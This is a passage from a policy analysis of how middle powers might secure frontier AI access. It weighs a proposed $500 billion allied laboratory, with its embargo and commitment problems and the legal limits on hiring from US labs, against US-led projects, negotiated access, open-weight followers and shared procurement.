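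Most of ASML's machines don't go to the United States. The biggest buyers are chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, including TSMC, which makes Nvidia's processors. An embargo would therefore first harm TSMC and the project's own supply of chips. It would also work slowly, because TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it already has, although they would need spare parts and ASML's engineers. The embargo would reduce the American companies' future growth, but it would leave the joint laboratory short of chips immediately.

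*The Future's Not Set*, guywj's reply to Leicht, observes that ASML gave Europe almost no leverage in past talks over export controls and attracted more American pressure instead. The United States could respond in areas where Europe is weaker, such as defence, finance and trade. Brookings recommends that middle powers not use their supply positions as leverage at all, because doing so would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It expects that Washington could answer even a more modest joint effort with chip licence conditions, semiconductor tariffs or pressure through security relationships.

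Leicht concedes that the threat is very risky and uses up bargaining power that could instead help members get access to American models. The threat would be more credible if Japan and South Korea took part, since they make memory, wafers and other equipment, but they are two of the countries Leicht least expects to join. The three founding members could threaten to withhold little beyond European machines and optics and some raw materials.

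### A private deal for one member

The United States could offer one government a better deal than membership instead of fighting the whole coalition. Leicht's example is Britain, which might get large American data centres and a broad exemption from export controls in return for leaving.

Suppose a member has promised $50 billion to the project and expects its share of the results to be worth $80 billion. If everyone stays, it gains $30 billion. Washington now offers it a deal worth $40 billion. The table shows the member's net gain in billions of dollars. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

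| | The others stay | The others leave |
|---|---|---|
| **Members can withdraw their money** | | |
| It stays | 30 | −10 |
| It leaves | 40 | 15 |
| **All money is locked in from the start** | | |
| It stays | 30 | 10 |
| It leaves | −10 | −35 |

When members can withdraw their money, this member does better by leaving, whatever the others do. If the others stay, it gets 40 by leaving and 30 by staying. If the others leave, the project collapses, and a member that stayed has wasted the $10 billion already spent. A member that left gets an American offer worth only 15, because Washington has less reason to be generous when there is no coalition left to break up. Every member can reason this way, so they may all leave and get 15 each, although they could have had 30 each by staying.

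Leicht's remedy is to make members hand over most of their resources at the beginning, with no way to get them back. In the interview, Leicht went further and said governments would put all their money into one pot on the first day. In the lower half of the table, the member has already paid its $50 billion, and staying is now better whether the others stay or leave. Leaving would mean giving up that money for a deal worth 40. If the others leave, their money stays behind, and a weaker project can continue.

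If the others stay and a member can take its money back, it leaves when the American deal is worth more than the project's value to it minus its contribution, which comes to $30 billion here. If the money is locked in, it leaves only when the deal is worth more than the project's full value to it, which is $80 billion. Locking in the funds therefore raises the amount Washington must offer by $50 billion, the size of the contribution.

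However, locked funds protect the project less well from its own failures than from outside offers, because the $80 billion is only an expectation. If it represents a 50 percent chance of results worth $160 billion, and bad news from the laboratory cuts that chance to 20 percent, V drops to $32 billion. The American offer of $40 billion is then enough to make leaving worthwhile, even though the member loses everything it paid.

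Locking in the money also makes it harder to persuade countries to join. A government that hasn't yet paid anything and can already get the $40 billion deal will prefer it to a net gain of $30 billion. Washington would then do best to make its offers early. Leicht seems to recognize this, asking whether Britain would join at all or would first seek a deal with the United States.

An early offer may already be on its way. The EU, Japan and South Korea have all signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that says countries can't combine the declaration with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter's immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. But officials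 could apply the same words to a joint laboratory.

Some contributions, such as electricity, visas and courts, can't be put into a shared fund. The host country still controls them and can slow the laboratory's work without formally leaving. Parliaments usually approve money year by year, so members would have to borrow most of the $500 billion at the start and transfer it to an account they no longer controlled. Few finance ministers would agree to that for a project with no customers. Leicht adds a less strict version, in which governments own shares in the company but lose them if they leave early.

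### Recruiting from American laboratories

Leicht wants the laboratory to hire most of its researchers from the leading American companies, because their employees know unpublished methods. The essay calls this kind of hiring "somewhat legal industrial espionage". The laboratory would have to hire them soon, because the companies are dividing their research into sealed teams, so each employee knows less of the whole, and AI agents are reducing the need for staff to share methods.

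The proposed pay is very high. Seven founders would share about $2.5 billion, and some 3,000 technical staff would cost about $40 billion over four years, or $3.3 million a year each. The laboratory would have to pay in cash because its shares would be much less attractive than those of an American company about to go public.

It would also have to compensate recruits for the shares they lose by leaving their employers. AI companies pay partly in shares that employees receive over several years, and people who leave lose those not yet received. Leicht sets aside at least $10 billion for this, about $3 million per recruit. Anthropic's share offering in November valued the company at up to $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), so $10 billion is about 1 percent of that one company's value. The amount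 per recruit is probably enough for ordinary engineers but too little for many senior researchers. But a stock market listing lets employees sell the shares they already own, and some may then care less about money and more about what they work on.

Trade-secret law limits what recruits can bring. In California, companies generally cannot stop employees from joining a competitor. People may use their general skills and experience anywhere, but they may not take documents, code or specific secret methods. General skill can be hard to tell apart from a secret method when the secret is a training recipe that someone remembers. Anthony Levandowski downloaded thousands of files before leaving Google's self-driving car project. Uber, which bought Levandowski's new company, later settled the resulting lawsuit for shares worth about $245 million, and Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing a trade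 secret.

A government-owned laboratory would face greater legal risk than Uber did. The US Economic Espionage Act makes it a separate offence, punishable by up to 15 years in prison, to steal trade secrets to benefit a foreign government or an organisation it substantially owns. An engineer who might risk a civil lawsuit to join a start-up could reasonably refuse to risk prison. The laboratory could reduce the risk by keeping new hires away from problems they worked on before and recording how its own teams developed each method, but it would then lose much of what Leicht wants to hire them for.

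Washington could also try to stop the recruitment itself. In October 2022 it restricted how American citizens and permanent residents could support advanced chip production in China, and many engineers left Chinese companies within days. It has never imposed such a restriction on work for an ally. A similar rule for frontier AI would cut the laboratory off from Americans and many foreigners who have settled in California.

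Researchers who did come would expect AI agents to do much of the work. According to Leicht, Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models, and other companies could do the same. Leicht hopes that OpenAI might sell access to its models, either to look more open than its rival or because it doubts that the project will succeed. The laboratory could also offer to run the agents on its own chips, which would help a company that is short of chips. It could fall back on Chinese open models, but that would be slower.

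The $3 billion for agents looks adequate if somebody is willing to sell them. At the $26.54 per task that Artificial Analysis measured for Claude Fable 5.2, it would pay for about 113 million tasks in 18 months, or around 100 per employee on every working day. But the American companies use better agents internally than they sell, so the laboratory would be behind, however much it spent on agents, until it had trained a good coding model of its own. Training that model would have to be its first goal.

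### How others responded

guywj, the essay's most direct critic, accepts most of it and calls it the best thing written on sovereign AI, but fears that readers will conclude that nothing can be done. guywj would first form a coalition to pool its members' strengths in the supply chain, such as Dutch chipmaking machines, Korean memory chips and Canadian energy, and bargain for access to American models. The United States could still split the coalition by dealing with members one by one, but a failure would cost far less than $500 billion. If the bargaining failed, the coalition could then build a laboratory.

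It makes sense to test whether the members can stay together before they spend the money, but the delay is a weakness. If the test took a year, a later project would cost at least $200 billion more by Leicht's estimate. The members would also have revealed how far they were willing to go with their threats, and Washington would have had a year to find other suppliers or strike private deals.

Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht for 80,000 Hours, asked why a lead of a few months in AI would be a disaster, since the United States already leads in many fields and other countries do well by buying its products. Leicht agreed that it would not be a disaster in the near term. The danger would come later, if AI sped up research and manufacturing so much that an early lead kept growing, for example because the leader patented each invention first. This is possible, but a treasury would have to accept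 a long chain of assumptions before it paid $100 billion to protect against it.

Leicht does not recommend starting yet either. In February, *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) advised middle powers to compete on how well they use frontier AI, and Leicht would still rather they bargain for access than build a rival model. For that view to change, governments would have to want the project and Washington would have to block the alternatives, for example by stopping chip sales even to ordinary data centres in allied countries. The November rule lets those sales continue.

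## Alternatives to a joint frontier model

A government that can't justify its share of Leicht's $500 billion laboratory has cheaper ways to seek secure access to advanced AI. It could join a project led by the United States or negotiate guaranteed access to American models. It could also back a developer that stays a few months behind the leaders, or share computers and purchasing with other countries without training a frontier model. These options compete with a joint laboratory for money and ministers' attention.

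### A project led by the United States

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a treaty organisation to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founders would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. Members would give up frontier training outside the organisation. The draft treaty, which also appears in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, requires the organisation's approval for any training run above 10^27 operations, ten times California's threshold.

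Forethought proposes an organisation based on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, with votes in proportion to investment. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, the other eight founders would share 15 percent, and countries that obey the rules would share 10 percent. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies would get no votes. The organisation would own the AI models and hire a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI to build them.

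Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders' condition protects allies because any four of the nine founders could block a major decision. The voting condition might not protect them, because if companies bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent of the votes, which is more than the two-thirds required. The draft treaty mentions only the voting condition, so allies would need to get the founders' condition restored.

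Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an earlier proposal that gives allies less control. It is a public-private partnership modelled on the American F-35 fighter programme, in which allies paid at three levels and received access and contracts in proportion. The computers would be in the United States, and its security agencies would protect them. Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions and consult the others, since it would not risk deadlock or being outvoted. Allies could use the model over a network, or a licensed body in each country could hold the weights and adapt them. The allies' main protection would be the right to complain and to leave.

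The best argument for either plan is that allies would get a frontier model for a fraction of its cost, without a confrontation over chips. In Forethought's plan, founders invest in proportion to their equity. If the largest training run costs $1 trillion by the end of the decade, as Forethought expects, the eight allies would pay 15 percent, or $150 billion. At the *Blueprint*'s growth rate, a leading run in 2030 would cost only about $38 billion, and the same share would be less than $6 billion.

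It would be difficult to bind the strongest member, the United States. Forethought proposes giving every founder's leaders access to kill switches for the data centres. It would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them required the consent of two-thirds. But the weights have to be unlocked to run the model, and half the chips would be on American soil. A US government that had decided to break the treaty could also disconnect the kill switches first. Forethought concedes that the US government might refuse the switches anyway, and suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those, which would leave the United States with its own share.

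Allies have some reason to worry that the United States would shut them out of a joint programme, because it has done so before. Belfield recalls that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project and were then excluded. Congress ended the sharing by law in 1946, despite Britain's wartime agreement with President Roosevelt. Cooperation resumed in 1958, after Britain had built its own atomic and hydrogen bombs, so a national programme may have been the better way to gain access to an American one. In 2019 the United States expelled Türkiye from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air defences, although it had paid about $1.4 billion into the programme.

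Intelsat is a more encouraging precedent. The American share began at 61 percent, and in 1973 a permanent agreement capped any member's vote at 40 percent. But the United States needed foreign partners to run a world satellite network, since a call needs a ground station at the other end, and it doesn't need them to use an AI model.

The US government also has little reason to start such a project now. American companies already raise large sums privately, which makes sharing costs less appealing. In September 2026 the White House would not even let Britain's AI Security Institute test new models before American agencies had. Forethought thinks a joint project would be more likely if American leaders came to expect AI to improve itself very quickly, but considers that the less likely scenario.

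### Negotiated access to American models

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, proposed in July 2026 that Canada seek access to frontier models through trade negotiations. Geist argues that Canada can't outspend the American companies and that many organisations can't rely on open models alone. The United States had just declined to renew its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, so the countries would be negotiating for years anyway.

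Geist wants a legal assurance that Canadian companies will face the same security requirements as American ones and won't be excluded by nationality. That would have helped in late June, when Mythos 5 became available again, but only to approved American organisations. If Washington refuses, Geist would accept a place ahead of other allies. That is a sensible request for one country, but allies can't all be ahead of one another, and if Canada won this priority, it would have less reason to build anything with Europe.

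Access deals do happen, but slowly and one at a time. Three Japanese banks reportedly received Mythos after the US treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister, according to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*. The EU took longer. Anthropic told the European Commission that it needed permission from the US government, which generally opposed sharing the model with foreign governments, according to La Tercera's *Anthropic abre acceso a su modelo Mythos a la Unión Europea*, which cites CNBC. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the promised access came three months late. By September 10, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Anthropic had released that model's successor,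 Mythos 5.1, nine days earlier.

Washington has gone further on chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes an agreement of November 23 to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Up to 100,000 can go to Qatar's national AI company, about as many as the EU plans for one of its largest gigafactories, and the other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. Qatar accepts security rules and continuous American monitoring, and the deal builds on an economic partnership that includes Qatari investment in the United States. A deal like this is worth more to an ally than a promise about models, because the ally can keep using the chips after the politics change.

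A deal with Washington can require major concessions. *The 'red line' in U.S. trade talks that sets Canada apart* (Smith, 2026) reported in September that Canada walked out of trade talks after American negotiators demanded a say in its future trade deals. Almost every other country that made a tariff deal under American pressure accepted some influence over its economic policy. Such influence might also cover joint AI projects. The EU has set its own limit, with a Commission spokesman saying in July that its legislation was "not up for negotiation", according to *Trump puts allies on notice* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a republished Axios story.

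The United States is also offering partner countries a more comfortable way to depend on it. Its AI export programme would connect their leading AI companies to American technology and help finance purchases, according to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*. Cohere or Mistral might benefit, but neither would then be much use as the core of an independent laboratory.

The main objection to access deals is that they may not hold. The current trade agreement lets each country take measures it considers necessary for its essential security, and most agreements have a similar exception. Washington could invoke the exception for any model it thought dangerous, which is when allies would most want guaranteed access. Leicht, who prefers bargaining for access to building a joint model, admits that no economic incentive truly binds the current administration.

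More modest terms might last longer than a broad right of access. Washington would give up little by granting a notice period, and even 30 days would have been much better than the 90 minutes Anthropic had in June. Allies could also ask for Belfield's licensed bodies, which would hold an American model's weights in allied countries. The United States could still refuse to provide the next version, but it couldn't switch off the current one from Washington.

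### Fast followers and open-weight models

A fast follower is a developer that aims to stay a short, fixed time behind the frontier at much lower cost. Many fast followers publish their models' weights.

Leicht argues that following the frontier is a problem whether or not Washington closes it to foreigners. If it is closed, a follower can no longer see what to copy or use the leading models' answers as training data, and a second-best model is of little use against a rival with the best one. If it stays open, allies can buy the better American model instead of spending money on their own. Leicht adds that the leaders' private AI agents speed up the leaders' research, so a follower may fall further behind. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that the effects of even a permanent two-month lag could quickly compound.

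For now, open models lag closed ones by only a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date a publicly released closed model first reached the same score. By this measure, on December 3 the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six. In May, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January. Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

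These figures probably understate the lag of open models somewhat. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't practise on. The lag is also wider in cybersecurity, the field where allies have most to fear from losing access. In October, Barry put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. All of these studies measure the lag from the date an American company releases a model, although the company may have been using it privately for some time.

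Leicht's dilemma is convincing at the extremes, but most restrictions so far have been in between. Suppose Washington let allies keep using every American model released before January 1 but barred them from newer ones. A follower three months behind would catch up with the best permitted model in April and be the better choice from then on. In cybersecurity, where the lag is seven months, it would catch up in August. An 18-day ban like the one in June would end long before either date. A follower is therefore useful against a restriction that lasts longer than its lag, if it can keep up its pace without learning from the newest American models.

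Sensitive government work is another middle case. An intelligence agency or a tax office may be unwilling to send its files to an American company's servers, even when access is unrestricted. Such a body needs model weights it can keep on its own premises and train further on its own data. For many of these jobs, a model from six months ago is good enough. Leicht accepts this and would encourage followers through ordinary economic policy, but not through a large joint project.

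Allies may not need to build a follower model themselves. Kimi and Ergo are already available to download. Mistral Large 4 is weaker than several Chinese open models. Brookings thinks cheap Chinese models near the frontier weaken the commercial case for spending heavily on another general-purpose model. An allied follower would mainly serve customers who don't trust Chinese weights, and Amazon now offers those customers an alternative.

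Running the best open models also takes a lot of hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, lists 64 or more AI processors for running the earlier Kimi K3. Mistral borrowed roughly $60,000 per processor for its hardware near Paris, and at that rate 64 processors would cost about $4 million. A ministry can afford that, but a small hospital would have to share the hardware with others.

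Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, make the best case for funding a shared model that trails the frontier. They think customers can change model suppliers so easily that competition will keep prices low, and that most of the profit will go to chipmakers and to companies that reorganise their work around AI. They therefore argue that middle powers should concentrate on that reorganisation. But this strategy fails if one supplier locks in the market or a government rations access, so they want a coalition to fund an open model one or two tiers behind the frontier as insurance.

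One reader objected in a comment under their article that if models are becoming a cheap commodity, Europe has no reason to spend a lot of money making one. But the present competition depends on companies the allies don't control. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, could stop publishing its weights, or Beijing could tell it to. The value of insuring against this depends on how likely it is, and the insurance would cost far less than Leicht's budget. Another commenter, a co-author of the CERN for AI plan, said that Chinese open models do worse in independent tests than their developers report. He or she had also moved away from wanting a publicly funded laboratory to compete directly at the frontier.

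Washington might resist a successful allied follower as well. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that an open model reliably four months behind the frontier would put American security agencies "on a clock", because every dangerous ability would reach criminals and hostile states four months later. It would also give companies worth about $1 trillion only four months to sell each model before a free one undercut it. Chinese developers already cause both problems, so an allied model no better than theirs would change little.

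### Shared capacity short of a frontier model

The remaining option is to share inputs and customers and leave frontier models to others, at least at first. ECFR's capability club, proposed in February 2026, would do this in stages, starting with joint research into new kinds of AI, such as AI for robots. Europe would open its gigafactories to partners in return for a reasonable payment and access to their computers, such as Britain's public AI machines and those Canada is planning. The club would put off regulation because Japan, India and most of the other members care more about innovation.

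Parts of this plan are already under way. EFAI resembles the research programme, though all its members are in the EU, and Canada joined EuroHPC in October. The club is popular because countries can join without giving up their own companies or machines. For the same reason, it may never produce a model that could replace an American one. ECFR acknowledges that turning a new method into a useful product would still require large computers.

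In September, Brookings proposed a larger plan called "modular sovereignty". Countries would pool whatever needs scale, including chips, datasets and some large training runs, and each would control its own applications. They would concentrate on AI for physical systems such as power grids, railways and hospitals, where the supplier's nationality matters to the buyer. China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so Brookings advises against competing on price. A port authority might pay more for a European or Korean control system to avoid a Chinese one.

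The most original part of the Brookings proposal is its procurement plan. EU public authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. If they reserved 1 percent of that for AI systems from member countries, they would spend €20 billion a year on them, twice all the public money planned for the gigafactories. Japan and South Korea would open their own tenders in return, and all the governments would draw on money they already spend. Brookings admits that world trade rules limit such favouritism, and its plan would rely heavily on the rules' security exceptions.

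Public buyers such as hospitals would bear the risk of getting a worse system for more money if they had to buy from member countries. Governments could reduce that risk by setting a minimum standard for the product and letting hospitals buy elsewhere if no member's product met it. They would also need to make one body responsible for delivering a product. Brookings says Gaia-X, an earlier European cloud project, failed because it had a standards association with little capital and nobody was responsible for a product.

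Brookings estimates that the modular effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, roughly the same order of magnitude as Leicht's laboratory. It proposes starting with Noetra, the Japanese robotics effort, which has 44 investors but does not expect its model for robots until about 2030. In the meantime, the modular effort would not give a bank something like Mythos. But after coalition members had bought from one another's companies for a few years, they would know which members keep their promises, and they would have customers ready if they later decided to train a frontier model.

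### Costs and commitments compared

| | Cost to the partners | Dependence on the United States | Time to benefit | What partners must agree on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led project | about $6 billion to $150 billion for eight allies to fund one run in 2030 | very high | years, and only if Washington wants it | an American majority and an end to rival frontier training |
| Negotiated access | little public money, but trade or policy concessions | high; lower where allies hold chips or weights | months | nothing if each bargains alone; common demands if they bargain together |
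| Fast follower | nothing to download an open model; hundreds of millions of dollars or more to train one | chips, and American models to learn from | immediate for existing models; a year or more for a new one | who trains it, how far behind it may fall, and whether it stays open |
| Shared research, chips and procurement | from existing budgets up to several hundred billion dollars | chips | months for shared computers; 2028 to 2030 for new industrial models | reciprocal access and a fixed share of public purchasing |
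| Joint frontier model | about $500 billion by Leicht's estimate | chips, and at first American AI agents | at least two years | money, sites, leadership, ownership, secrecy and terms of exit |
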